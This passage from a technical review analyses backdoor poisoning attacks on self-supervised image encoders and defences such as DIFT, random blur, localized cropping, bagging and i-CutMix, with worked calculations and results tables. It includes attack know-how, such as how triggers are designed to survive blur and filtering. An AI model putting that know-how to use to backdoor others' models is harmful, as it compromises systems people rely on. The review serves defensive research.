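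The limit also grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With 512 images in a batch, 100 epochs of CIFAR-10 take about 9,800 steps, so $(K-1)(K-2)$ is about 96 million. An upper limit that keeps rising during training can't explain why some embeddings move closer together. The limit also applies to any two images $z$ and $z'$, so if it were tight enough to matter, all embeddings would be close, including clean ones, and there would be no dense cluster to find.

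The theorem doesn't imply even that a large enough poison ratio and a strong enough trigger make any two embeddings nearly identical, which is how Zhu and colleagues interpret it. If every image is poisoned and $C$ is infinite, the square bracket is zero, but the terms with $s$ and $L$ alone remain and still grow with $K$.

A further proposition covers the relevant case, pairs of triggered images, but it assumes the clustering it was meant to explain. It assumes that adding the trigger brings any two images closer in the embedding space by some factor greater than 1. The case for DIFT therefore rests on density measurements, which support it well for CTRL.

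Clustering is not "inherent" to backdoors in general. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes an attack that trains the encoder to give poisoned images the same distribution of embeddings as clean ones, which hides them from clustering defences. The attacker must control the training, so a defender who pretrains their own encoder doesn't face this threat. DIFT's main experiments don't include an attacker who weakens or varies the trigger to loosen the cluster.

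### How early is epoch 100?

Zhu and colleagues say that DIFT detects poisoned images early in training. They plot its precision and the number of images it finds over epochs 100 to 140, and report that the number settles early. These epochs would be reasonably early (20% to 28% of the way through) in a 500-epoch run, the length Li, Pang and colleagues used in similar experiments, but they would be in the second half of a 200-epoch run.

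Although DIFT filters the images early in training, its density test can work only after the encoder has begun to give triggered images similar embeddings, so the backdoor has to start forming first. The ASR of 86.4% without fine-tuning suggests that most of the backdoor had formed before the filtering, since the rest of the training, on filtered images, did little to remove it. The plot starts at epoch 100, so it doesn't show how well detection works before then.

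DIFT saves a lot of computation, whichever epoch it finds the backdoor in. Filtering and retraining takes two full training runs, while DIFT takes one, plus the embeddings it computes after each epoch. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, and SimCLR trains on two views of each image, so embedding every image once should add about a sixth to the computation for an epoch. Forty epochs of checking would take roughly as much computation as seven epochs of training.

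Label spreading may be a bigger obstacle for large collections. Zhu and colleagues use a version that gives every pair of images a weight. CIFAR-10 therefore needs 2.5 billion weights, or about 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. ImageNet-100, with around 130,000 images, needs 135 gigabytes, and a million images would need 8 terabytes. A defender with a web-sized collection would have to restrict the weights to near neighbours.

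### Trusted images with class labels

DIFT uses a small trusted set of ten images per class. That is 100 images for CIFAR-10 (0.2% of the training set) and 1,000 for CIFAR-100 (2%). Zhu and colleagues compare this favourably with the 5% that some other defences require.

But the defender has to know each anchor's class, because DIFT averages the distances class by class. ASSET's 1,000 trusted images need no labels. Ten labels per class are easy to get for a benchmark, but someone who pretrains on a billion web photographs has no list of classes, and any list they drew up would be incomplete. Near-identical pictures of something that no anchor represents, such as one product photographed for hundreds of online shops, would form a dense group far from every anchor, so DIFT would probably flag them.

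The same could happen in an unpoisoned training set. Some images are always the densest, and a mixture of two bell curves will divide the images into two groups even if there is no real difference between them. Intersecting the lists removes clean images that appear on only some of them, but a group of near-duplicates would probably be on every list. DIFT would then push the group apart and leave it out of the remaining epochs. The main paper doesn't report a run on unpoisoned data. In that test, ASSET's labelled version flagged more than a third of CIFAR-10.

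### The patch attacks

Besides CTRL, Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against CorruptEncoder and the patch attack of Saha and colleagues. They state that it also works against both, but give the figures only in the appendix.

Zhu and colleagues put a 5×5-pixel patch at a fixed position. In Li and colleagues' tests, a patch fixed in the corner did no better than chance even without a defence, though one nearer the middle would survive more crops. A low ASR for this attack is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended ASR.

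## Adding random blur to the training augmentations

The density filter, ASSET and DIFT all try to find the poisoned images. A defender can instead keep every image and change the augmentations to make the trigger harder for the encoder to learn. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against Backdoor Attacks On SSL*, Satpathy, Nilaksh and Rajwade (2024) tried this against CTRL by adding Gaussian blur of random strength to the usual augmentations. The defence needs no trusted images, labels or second training run.

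### A trigger that hardly varies

Satpathy and colleagues start from the idea that an encoder learns whatever varies least. In the poisoned images, the trigger varies least, so the defender should vary it with changes, such as blur, that leave the content of the picture recognisable.

The standard augmentations already do this to a patch, but much less to CTRL's ripple, which covers the whole image. Li and colleagues took their augmentations from earlier work. They cropped each image to between 20% and 100% of its area, enlarged the crop to full size, flipped some images, changed the colours of 80% of views and turned 20% grey.

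Enlarging a crop stretches CTRL's ripple, and turning a view grey removes most of it, because CTRL alters only the colour channels. But if each view has a 20% chance of turning grey, both views keep their colour in 64% of pairs, so the encoder still has many chances to match one ripple with another.

### What blur does to the ripple

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights form a small grid called the kernel, and the width $\sigma$ of the bell curve sets how far the averaging reaches. Write $x$ for the clean image, $t$ for the ripple, $y = x + t$ for the poisoned image and $k * y$ for the result of blurring $y$ with kernel $k$. Because blurring is a linear operation,

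$$k * y = k * (x + t) = k * x + k * t$$

The blurred poisoned image is the blurred clean image plus the blurred trigger. If the kernel $k$ were fixed, the blurred trigger $k * t$ would be fainter than the original trigger $t$ but still the same in every poisoned image, so Satpathy and colleagues draw a new blur strength each time.

They also point out that the ripple isn't perfectly constant even before blurring, because CTRL clips pixel values to the valid range, which distorts the ripple wherever the picture is very bright or very dark. They argue that blurring amplifies these differences between images and illustrate this with two example pictures, but the derivation doesn't establish it.

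A calculation of our own making, not taken from the paper, gives a sense of the sizes. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and CTRL by default strengthens the frequencies 15 and 31. Suppose that each is a diagonal component, with the same frequency across and down. Frequency 15 is then a coarse ripple that repeats about every four pixels, and frequency 31 is a fine one that repeats about every two. Blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies a diagonal component of frequency $m$ by

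$$\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{\pi m \sigma}{32}\Big)^2\right)$$

A blur width of 0.8 pixels leaves about 25% of the coarse ripple, and a width of 1.0 leaves about 11%. Both leave less than 1% of the fine ripple. A width of 0.5 leaves more than half of the coarse ripple.

From these figures, the blur seems to work differently from how Satpathy and colleagues describe. A blurred wave is the same wave with a smaller amplitude, so random blur varies the strength of each ripple and their relative strength, but not their shape. An encoder that recognises a dog in both bright and dim light could presumably also recognise a ripple at several strengths. Blur may therefore help mainly by weakening the trigger. A comparison of random blur with a fixed blur of similar average strength would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

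Part of the trigger can still get through. If cropping comes before blurring, as is common, a crop half as wide and half as high as the image is enlarged before it is blurred. Enlarging it doubles the length of the coarse ripple, and by the same calculation, blur of width 1.0 then leaves about 58% of the ripple. Some views are not blurred at all, because each augmentation is applied with only a certain probability. If that probability were one half, a quarter of all pairs would have no blur in either view.

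Satpathy and colleagues do not give the range of blur widths or the kernel size, so readers cannot calculate how much of the ripple remained in their experiments. A small kernel cuts off the edges of the bell curve, which lets more of the ripple through. With a 3×3-pixel kernel and a nominal width of 1.0, about 26% of the coarse ripple would survive instead of 11%.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

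The experiments used SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. Like BYOL, SimSiam uses no negatives, but it does not need a slow-moving second network. The SimCLR and BYOL encoders trained for 800 epochs. A nearest-neighbour classifier gave each image the class of the training images whose embeddings were closest to its own.

The poison ratio was 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 ratio poisons 200 of the target class's 500 images, so it avoids the whole-class problem that affects DIFT's results. The last column is calculated from the two ASR columns.

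| Training method | Dataset | ACC without blur | ACC with blur | ASR without blur | ASR with blur | Relative fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 89.4% | 83.6% | 35.5% | 57% |
| SimCLR | CIFAR-100 | 49.8% | 56.2% | 95.5% | 39.0% | 59% |
| BYOL | CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 90.5% | 91.3% | 19.2% | 79% |
| BYOL | CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 59.4% | 92.9% | 15.0% | 84% |
| SimSiam | CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 89.3% | 59.4% | 15.5% | 74% |
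| SimSiam | CIFAR-100 | 55.1% | 60.3% | 86.8% | 40.6% | 53% |

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 83.6% to 35.5% while accuracy rose from 85.0% to 89.4%. Satpathy and colleagues report that ASR fell by 60 to 85%, depending on the dataset and method, but their table shows relative reductions of 53 to 84%, with three of the six settings below 60%. The claim matches the table even less well if it means percentage points, because the drops range from 44 to 78 points and only the two for BYOL exceed 60.

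The paper gives one figure per setting and uses a single target class throughout, so it is hard to say why blur worked much better for BYOL than for SimCLR, or why SimSiam had the lowest remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 and the highest on CIFAR-100.

Satpathy and colleagues also tried two other attacks, but both were weak even without blur, so the results provide little evidence about its effect. A patch attack with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 17.3% without blur and 17.4% with it. FIBA, an attack from medical imaging, blends the low frequencies of another picture into each poisoned image. Its ASR stayed at about 10%, the same as chance. The researchers attribute FIBA's failure to its trigger varying from image to image, which fits their theory.

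### Where the extra accuracy came from

Adding blur raised accuracy by four to eight points, whereas most defences reduce it somewhat. The gain did not come from removing the backdoor, because blur raised accuracy by almost the same amount when Satpathy and colleagues trained on unpoisoned data. In that test, it rose from 84.7% to 89.3% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and from 48.4% to 55.9% on CIFAR-100. The researchers attribute the gain to blur removing fine detail, which makes the encoder rely on the overall structure of the picture.

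That may be true, but Satpathy and colleagues also started from a low accuracy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, trained SimCLR on clean CIFAR-10 with the same four kinds of augmentation and no blur, and reached 90.4%. On CIFAR-100 they reached 61.1%, five points more than Satpathy and colleagues did with blur. A better training recipe can therefore raise accuracy at least as much as the blur did.

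Blur slightly reduced accuracy with an encoder that was already well trained. Sun and colleagues added it to SimSiam on ImageNet-100 with CTRL's poison in the training set, and ACC fell from 73.7% to 71.0%. In a second run with a different attack, it fell from 74.0% to 73.0%. ImageNet-100's pictures are larger and more varied than CIFAR's, so the two groups' results don't strictly conflict, but a defender should not count on blur to improve accuracy.

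The training recipe also affects the attack. In Sun and colleagues' runs without blur, CTRL had an ASR of 32.2% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 35.5% that Satpathy and colleagues measured with blur. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from CTRL's published results to their stronger training. Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Li and colleagues went from 600 to 1,000 epochs, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.9%, but the ASR stayed above 75%. The stronger recipe also doesn't protect every dataset. On CIFAR-100, CTRL still had an ASR of 53.5% to 85.7% in Sun and colleagues' tests, so the 15.0% achieved there with blur and BYOL is a real improvement over stronger training.

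### How much of the backdoor is left

The remaining ASRs range from 15 to 41%, but chance is around 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The 15.5% for SimSiam on CIFAR-10 is therefore only slightly above chance, and Li and colleagues measured 11.8% for a clean SimSiam encoder. The 15.0% for BYOL on CIFAR-100 is about 15 times chance, and the two worst results on that dataset are about 40 times chance.

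An attacker may also be able to raise these figures after pretraining by using a stronger trigger, because blur in pretraining does not limit the trigger used at test time. Li and colleagues kept the ripple in the training images at its default magnitude of 50 and varied it in the test images. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 36% at a test magnitude of 50 and 99% at 250. They did not use blur in this experiment, and Satpathy and colleagues did not vary the test ripple, so it is unknown how much a stronger trigger would raise the ASR of a blur-trained encoder, and the ASR of 35.5% may not hold at other trigger strengths.

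ASSET and DIFT brought CTRL's ASR down to 2 or 3% with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, so blur alone is a much weaker defence against this attack. Blur takes far less computation, and a defender could combine it with a filter, but none of these experiments tested that combination. Blur might make the filter less effective, since a filter that looks for dense clusters depends on the encoder having learned the trigger.

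Satpathy and colleagues recommend combining blur with their other defence, which acts when the classifier is in use. That defence converts each incoming image to its brightness channel, known as luma, and discards the colours in which CTRL hides its ripple. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR to 10.4% and reduced accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-100 the ASR was 3.2%, which they describe as indistinguishable from chance, although it is three times the chance rate. They report no results for the two defences together.

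The success of luma suggests a more direct change to the augmentations, turning more of the training views grey, though the paper does not test this. If each view had a 60% chance of turning grey, both views would keep their colour in only 16% of pairs. The encoder would then learn less about colour, which it needs to recognise many classes, and an attacker could respond by putting the ripple into the brightness channel, where it is easier to see.

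### Noise instead of blur

Li and colleagues also tried disturbing the ripple by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. CTRL kept a high ASR with noise levels up to 16/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel. At 25/255, the ASR dropped to 16% and accuracy fell by 2.1%. They attribute the drop in ASR to the ripple's small magnitude in the training images, which allows strong noise to mask it. This supports the view that weakening the trigger is enough, since noise neither blurs the ripple nor changes its average strength.

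The noise level is hard to choose because the right level depends on a trigger that the defender has never seen. Noise that is too weak does nothing, and noise that is too strong damages the encoder. The same applies to the width of the blur. Satpathy and colleagues saw some protection from noise in preliminary tests, but preferred blur because it also improved accuracy.

Strong augmentation may make later checks harder. Neural Cleanse searches a finished classifier for a small pattern that sends every image to one class, and flags a backdoor when its anomaly score exceeds 2. Li, Pang and colleagues found an average score of 0.72 for CTRL with SimCLR, compared with 4.57 for a patch trigger in a supervised model. They attribute the low score to the form of CTRL's trigger and the aggressive augmentations, which leave no stable pattern for the search to recover. If a backdoor forms despite added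 blur, this kind of inspection will probably miss it.

### Attackers who expect blur

CTRL's default frequencies are high, so blur easily weakens them, but an attacker can choose lower ones. Li and colleagues note that lower frequencies make the attack more effective but the ripple more visible.

Attackers have also adapted to blur when the training data is labelled. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a trigger of alternating light and dark pixels and tests it against blur with a 3×3 kernel. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 96.0% at a blur width of 0.5 but fell to almost zero at 1.0 and 2.0. The attacker then switched to a coarser checkerboard with blocks of 2×2 pixels and recovered much of the effect. This is expected, because a 3×3 kernel of width 1.0 leaves less than 1% of the pixel-sized pattern but about 20% of the coarser one. The adapted attack also changed the number of poisoned images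 and the strength of the trigger at test time, so the coarser pattern may not explain all of the recovery.

Sun and colleagues used optimisation to design a trigger that survives the victim's augmentations, including blur. They compared it with CTRL on ImageNet-100, using SimSiam and a poison ratio of 1%.

| Attack | ASR without blur | ASR with blur |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 35.6% | 1.0% |
| Optimised trigger | 98.6% | 99.1% |

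Blur reduced CTRL's ASR to 1.0%, the same as a clean encoder's, but had no effect on the optimised trigger. The test favoured the attacker, who had designed the trigger by simulating SimSiam with blur, the same method the victim used. However, the trigger also achieved ASRs of 96.5% and 99.8% on encoders trained without blur on the same dataset, using SimCLR and BYOL respectively.

This result also counts against the variance argument. Sun and colleagues' attack succeeds even though its trigger adapts to each picture, so the added pattern can differ between poisoned images. Variation between images is therefore not enough to keep a trigger out of an encoder. Success seems to depend on whether the altered images still share something the encoder can detect after augmentation.

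The optimised trigger also defeated other defences. On CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 5.4% of the poisoned images, or 27 of about 500, and wrongly flagged 32.2% of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues ran the version of ASSET that doesn't use labels, so its false alarm rate can reach the level that Gao and colleagues found with labels. The attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time after channel pruning, and 81.1% of the time after training a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on clean images.

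The trigger may not work reliably with SimCLR. Sun and colleagues' main result on CIFAR-10 is an ASR of 91.3%, but in their table of results at different SimCLR temperatures, the ASR is 12.2% at 0.2, 26.8% at 0.5 and 81.9% at 0.8. None of these matches the main result, and they used 0.2 in another SimCLR experiment in the paper. Either the table contains an error or the attack depends heavily on a setting the victim chooses.

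## Restricting how images are cropped

Blur weakens a faint ripple trigger but does little against a solid coloured patch. CorruptEncoder, the attack that pastes an object and a trigger into one background, reached an attack success rate of 89.9% against MoCo v2, whose standard augmentations include blur. The attack depends on where the two crops of an image fall, so Zhang and colleagues, who designed it, also tried restricting the crops as a defence.

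### How often two crops separate the object from the trigger

CorruptEncoder works when one crop shows only the object and the other shows only the trigger, because training then pulls the two embeddings together. To calculate how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues treat both crops as squares of the same side $s$, placed independently at random. For crops $V_1$ and $V_2$, they define

$$p_1(s) = \Pr\{V_1 \text{ lies inside the object}\}$$

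$$p_2(s) = \Pr\{V_2 \text{ contains the whole trigger and no part of the object}\}$$

The conditions differ because the object is much larger than the trigger. A crop of a dog's flank still carries features of the dog, but the encoder has to see the whole trigger to recognise the pattern. If $s$ is equally likely to take any value up to $S$, the shorter side of the picture, the overall probability is

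$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with the object and trigger side by side, $p$ is highest when the object sits in a corner, the trigger sits in the centre of the remaining space, and the picture is no taller than the object. They could not derive the picture's best width exactly, but they found numerically that it is about twice the object's width. In their experiments, the ASR also peaked at that ratio.

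For example, suppose a 200-pixel square object fills the left half of a picture 400 pixels wide and 200 high, and a 40-pixel square trigger sits in the centre of the right half. The top-left corner of a 100-pixel square crop can be anywhere in an area 300 pixels wide and 100 high. The crop lies inside the object for a third of these positions, so $p_1 = 0.33$. It contains the whole trigger for $60 \times 60$ of the $300 \times 100$ positions, so $p_2 = 0.12$. The product of the two is 0.04.

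Averaged over all crop sizes, $p$ is about 2.2%, or 4.5% if the object may be in either crop. This share is small, but with 650 poisoned images and 200 epochs, training would include about 5,800 such pairs.

### Taking the second crop from near the first

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called localized cropping, which makes these pairs much rarer. It takes the first crop at random as usual, enlarges that region by a fraction $\delta$ (0.2 by default), and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region.

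In the example above, this reduces $p$ to zero. A first crop inside the object is at most 200 pixels wide, so a 20% enlargement reaches at most 40 pixels beyond the object, but the trigger starts 80 pixels away. If the first crop shows only the trigger, the enlarged region may overlap the object slightly, but a second crop of the same size cannot fit inside that overlap.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, with a poison ratio of 0.5%, and tested it on 100 other classes. They compared localized cropping with several alternatives, and also tested CorruptEncoder+, a stronger version of the attack that uses a few more pictures of the target class.

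| Defence | ACC, no attack | ACC, CorruptEncoder | ACC, CorruptEncoder+ | ASR, no attack | ASR, CorruptEncoder | ASR, CorruptEncoder+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 0.4 | 89.9 | 97.8 |
| Localized cropping | 56.2 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No random cropping | 32.4 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Cropping as the only augmentation | 44.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 0.3 | 69.3 | 75.7 |
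| ContrastiveCrop | 61.3 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 98.5 |
| Distillation, 5% clean data | 49.5 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Distillation, 20% clean data | 58.2 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Localized cropping reduced CorruptEncoder's attack success rate from 89.9% to 0.9%, the same as for an unpoisoned encoder trained with localized cropping. Accuracy fell by about five points. Removing random cropping altogether also stopped the attack, but accuracy fell by about 30 points.

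ContrastiveCrop, a published method designed to keep both crops on the main object, gave no protection. Zhang and colleagues explain that the area it identifies as the object soon includes the trigger.

Saha and colleagues tried to repair the backdoored encoder by distillation, training a new encoder to imitate it on clean images. When the clean set was 20% the size of the training set, distillation kept two points more accuracy than localized cropping. At 5%, it kept about seven points less. Localized cropping needs no clean images, labels or second training run, so it requires the least extra data and training of the effective defences in the table.

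The choice of $\delta$ matters a great deal, as a further test against CorruptEncoder shows:

| $\delta$ | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.7% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary cropping | 61.2% | 89.9% |

Increasing $\delta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 recovers about two points of accuracy but lets part of the backdoor return. Increasing it to 0.5 restores almost all the lost accuracy but also most of the backdoor. A defender can measure accuracy but not the ASR of an unknown trigger, so tuning $\delta$ for accuracy would lead to a value that gives little or no protection.

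The result at 0.5 also shows a limit of the probability model. In the worked example, $p$ is still zero at that setting, because an enlarged region that starts inside the object can reach at most 100 pixels beyond it and the trigger ends at 120. Real objects and crops vary in shape, but pairs that the formula leaves out probably also contribute to the backdoor. For example, one crop might show most of a dog and a small part of the trigger, while the other shows the whole trigger and a little of the dog.

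### What distant crops teach an encoder

Localized cropping lowers accuracy from 60.8% to 56.2% even without an attack, so the crops themselves cause the loss. Zhang and colleagues measure the drop but do not investigate its cause. A likely reason is that distant crops make the training task harder in a way that helps the encoder learn. If one view shows a dog's muzzle and the other its hind legs, the encoder cannot match them by comparing shapes or textures point by point. It has to represent what the two parts have in common, such as the kind of animal, and a classifier later needs that information.

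Nearby crops mostly show the same part of the image. In the 400-by-200 picture, two independent crops of side 100 share about 20% of their area on average, and 44% of pairs do not overlap. With localized cropping at $\delta = 0.2$, the two crops share at least 81% of their area if the defender centres the enlarged region on the first crop. The encoder can match crops that overlap this much by their edges and fur texture, without learning how a muzzle relates to a leg.

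The test of different $\delta$ values fits this explanation, since accuracy rose steadily as the second crop was allowed to move further from the first. The drop in accuracy without any cropping also fits, because both views then show the whole picture.

If this is right, the defence and the accuracy loss have the same cause. The encoder learns to associate a muzzle with a leg from pairs of views in which one shows the muzzle and the other shows the leg. CorruptEncoder uses the same kind of pair to make it associate a dog with a trigger. Without labels, a cropping rule cannot distinguish the useful association from the harmful one.

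### A patch on images of the target class

The patch attack of Saha and colleagues puts the trigger directly on pictures of the target class, so two nearby crops can both contain it. They found that a backdoor formed when both views contained the trigger and almost disappeared when only one did. Their results suggest that localized cropping would not stop this attack and might even strengthen it.

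A rough calculation supports this concern. In a 224-pixel square image with a 50-pixel patch in the centre, two independent 120-pixel square crops both contain the whole patch in about 21% of pairs. If the second crop comes from a region around the first that is 20% wider and taller, the figure rises to about 38%.

The opposite could also happen, because when the crops nearly coincide, the dog changes almost as little between views as the patch does, so detecting the patch helps the encoder less. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

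CorruptEncoder's results suggest that a backdoor does not always form when the trigger and part of the object appear together in both views. Large crops of its poisoned images often contain both, and localized cropping gives many pairs in which both views do, yet no measurable backdoor formed. This evidence is weak because the poisoned images used only three different pictures of the target class, while the patch attack uses hundreds.

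Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against their own two attacks. They may have seen less need to include the patch attack because its ASR in their MoCo v2 runs was only 5.5% on the pretraining classes and 14.3% on the other 100. But defenders cannot dismiss the patch attack as too weak to matter, because Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, measured its ASR on ImageNet-100 at 50.9% for MoCo v2 and 70.2% for BYOL. They trained for 300 epochs, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 200 for MoCo v2, which may explain part of the difference.

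The same doubt applies to CTRL, because moving the crops closer together does not separate its picture-wide ripple from the object.

Saha and colleagues also considered defending against the patch by using older training tasks without paired views, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from an image or predicting how far it has been rotated. These tasks produce much weaker encoders, and in their test with Rottweilers as the target class, both gave an accuracy of about 20%, compared with 49.9% for MoCo v2.

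### Stopping early, voting and removing crops

In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) tested three changes to training against an earlier attack that also exploits cropping. In its main form, the attack uses no trigger. The attacker picks one ordinary image, such as a particular photograph of a stop sign, and tries to make the classifier trained later assign it to a wrong class, called the target class. Each poisoned image joins that photograph to a picture of the target class, so that one crop may show the photograph and another the picture.

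Liu and colleagues pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 or Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 small photographs) at a poison ratio of 1%, then trained a classifier on STL-10. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR.

| Defence | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% / 80% | 63.7% / 70% |
| Bagging | 43.1% / 0% | 41.5% / 0% |
| No random cropping | 39.1% / 10% | 38.0% / 10% |

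The attack success rates are coarse. By default, each averages ten trials with one chosen image per trial, so 10% means the attack worked once.

Removing random cropping cost 32 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26 on Tiny-ImageNet, similar to the 30 points in Zhang and colleagues' test.

Bagging trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Liu and colleagues trained 100 encoders on 500 images each and added a classifier to each encoder before taking the vote. The method has a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned images cannot change the result, but the guarantee depends on most of the encoders being trained without any poisoned images. At a poison ratio of 1%, a sample of 500 contains about five poisoned images on average, and fewer than one encoder in 100 would have a sample with none.

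The guarantee therefore does not explain the ASR of 0%. With these sample sizes, it could cover at most about 70 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, because with more than that, over half the samples would contain at least one. The attack probably failed because an encoder trained on 500 images learns little from any of them, including the poisoned ones. That would also explain why accuracy fell by 28 points. Bagging also adds computation at classification, since every image has to pass through 100 encoders.

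Early stopping ends either pretraining or classifier training after fewer epochs. Liu and colleagues found that both versions lowered accuracy along with the attack success rate. They show this in plots and don't recommend a stopping point.

Early stopping could be counterproductive against CorruptEncoder. Chen and colleagues tracked the attack on ImageNet-100 and found that its attack success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs for MoCo v2 and BYOL, then often declined. A defender who stopped training during those early epochs would get a less accurate encoder with the backdoor near its strongest.

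Liu and colleagues also extended their attack to use a trigger, and the model then assigned 96.5% of triggered test images to the target class. They tested the defences only against the version without a trigger.

### Tests against Noisy Alignment

Noisy Alignment, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduce, also depends on the two crops showing different parts of a poisoned image. They tested two restrictions on cropping with ImageNet-100:

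| Cropping | ACC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 82.3% |
| Every crop covers at least 80% of the picture | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| No random cropping | 36.1% | 0.9% |

Both restrictions stopped the attack, but they had severe drawbacks. Crops normally cover at least 20% of the picture. If the minimum is raised to 80%, any two crops share at least 60% of the picture, and neither can show only one half of it.

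The larger minimum reduced accuracy by 23 points, while localized cropping reduced it by about five in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different classification tasks, but the gap is large. Overlap between crops can't fully explain it, because two crops that each cover 80% of a picture may share as little as three quarters of their area, slightly less than in the localized example. Localized cropping may preserve more accuracy because it still gives the encoder close-ups. One pair might show a paw and another the whole dog, whereas crops with a minimum of 80% always show nearly the whole scene.

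Localized cropping should therefore be a better choice against Noisy Alignment too, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

They tested distillation with clean sets of 5%, 10% and 25%. It brought the attack success rate below 1% but significantly reduced accuracy, a loss they show only in a plot.

Filtering was much less effective. PatchSearch, a filter made for self-supervised learning, looks for images containing a small patch that behaves like a trigger. With MoCo v2, it discarded 38,710 images, about 30% of the training set, but caught only 46.3% of the poisoned ones, and the ASR was still 61.0%. With SimSiam, it discarded 28,666 images and caught 49.1% of the poisoned ones, leaving an ASR of 77.1%. Chen and colleagues do not report the accuracy after filtering.

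The high ASRs are unsurprising because clean images were removed along with poisoned ones. In the MoCo v2 run, about 350 of the 650 poisoned images survived, but the training set also shrank by 30%, so the poison ratio fell only from 0.5% to about 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in PatchSearch, which caught 83.7% of the poisoned images in the ordinary patch attack but only 37.1% of those in CorruptEncoder. They attribute the difference to the varied backgrounds around CorruptEncoder's trigger.

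Other detectors did better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. SCAn, the statistical filter, identified the target class on CIFAR-10, but it flagged only 11.5% of the poisoned images with MoCo v2 and 28.7% with SimSiam. On ImageNet-100, it picked the wrong class with both methods. DeDe, which tries to reconstruct images from their embeddings, found 73% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet-100. Only 57% of the images it flagged on ImageNet-100 were poisoned.

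## Mixing or masking images during pretraining

Restricting the crops probably does little against a coloured patch on pictures of the target class, but two larger changes to training weaken this attack. The defender can paste parts of other images into the views, or replace view matching with a different task, such as filling in hidden parts of an image.

### Dividing the answer by area

CutMix, an augmentation for labelled training, cuts a rectangle out of one image, pastes it into another, and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If part of an ambulance photograph covers a quarter of a goose photograph, the label becomes 75% goose and 25% ambulance.

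In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested CutMix as a defence for labelled data. They report that it "greatly mitigates" backdoor attacks, a weaker claim than the title's "sanitizes". They also report that it raises validation accuracy by 9%, whereas most defences reduce accuracy.

i-CutMix adapts CutMix to unlabelled images. Since there are no labels to divide, it divides the training target between the two source images. In MoCo, each mixed image then has two correct matches, weighted by how much of its area each source fills.

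Let $q$ be the embedding of a mixed view in which a share $\lambda$ of the area still shows image $i$ and the rest comes from image $j$. Let $k_i$ and $k_j$ be the embeddings of the other, unmixed views of those images. For a MoCo-style method the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)}{\sum_n \exp(q\cdot k_n/\tau)} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\log \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\tau)}{\sum_n \exp(q\cdot k_n/\tau)}$$

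where the sum runs over all the candidates, including $k_i$, $k_j$ and the negatives. If $\lambda = 1$, this is the ordinary loss. BYOL has no list of candidates, but adding two BYOL losses with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ divides its target in the same way.

Suppose a 112-pixel square from the ambulance picture replaces a quarter of a 224-pixel goose picture, so $\lambda = 0.75$. The two fractions in the formula are the probabilities that the encoder assigns to the goose and the ambulance. If it ignores the pasted square and assigns them 0.99 and 0.001, the loss is 1.73. If it assigns 0.5 to each, the loss is 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.56, when the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. With a temperature of 0.2, the encoder reaches that minimum when the mixed view's similarity to the goose is 0.22 higher than its similarity to the ambulance, and its similarity to all other candidates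 is much lower. To minimise the loss, the encoder therefore has to capture how much of the mixed picture each image fills.

### A trigger in the wrong picture

Without mixing, the coloured square appears only on Rottweilers, so training never penalises an encoder for treating the square as a Rottweiler feature. With i-CutMix, a rectangle cut from a poisoned picture can carry the square into a photograph of an ambulance. If a 50-pixel square is in the centre of a 224-pixel picture, a 112-pixel rectangle placed at random inside the picture contains the whole square about 31% of the time.

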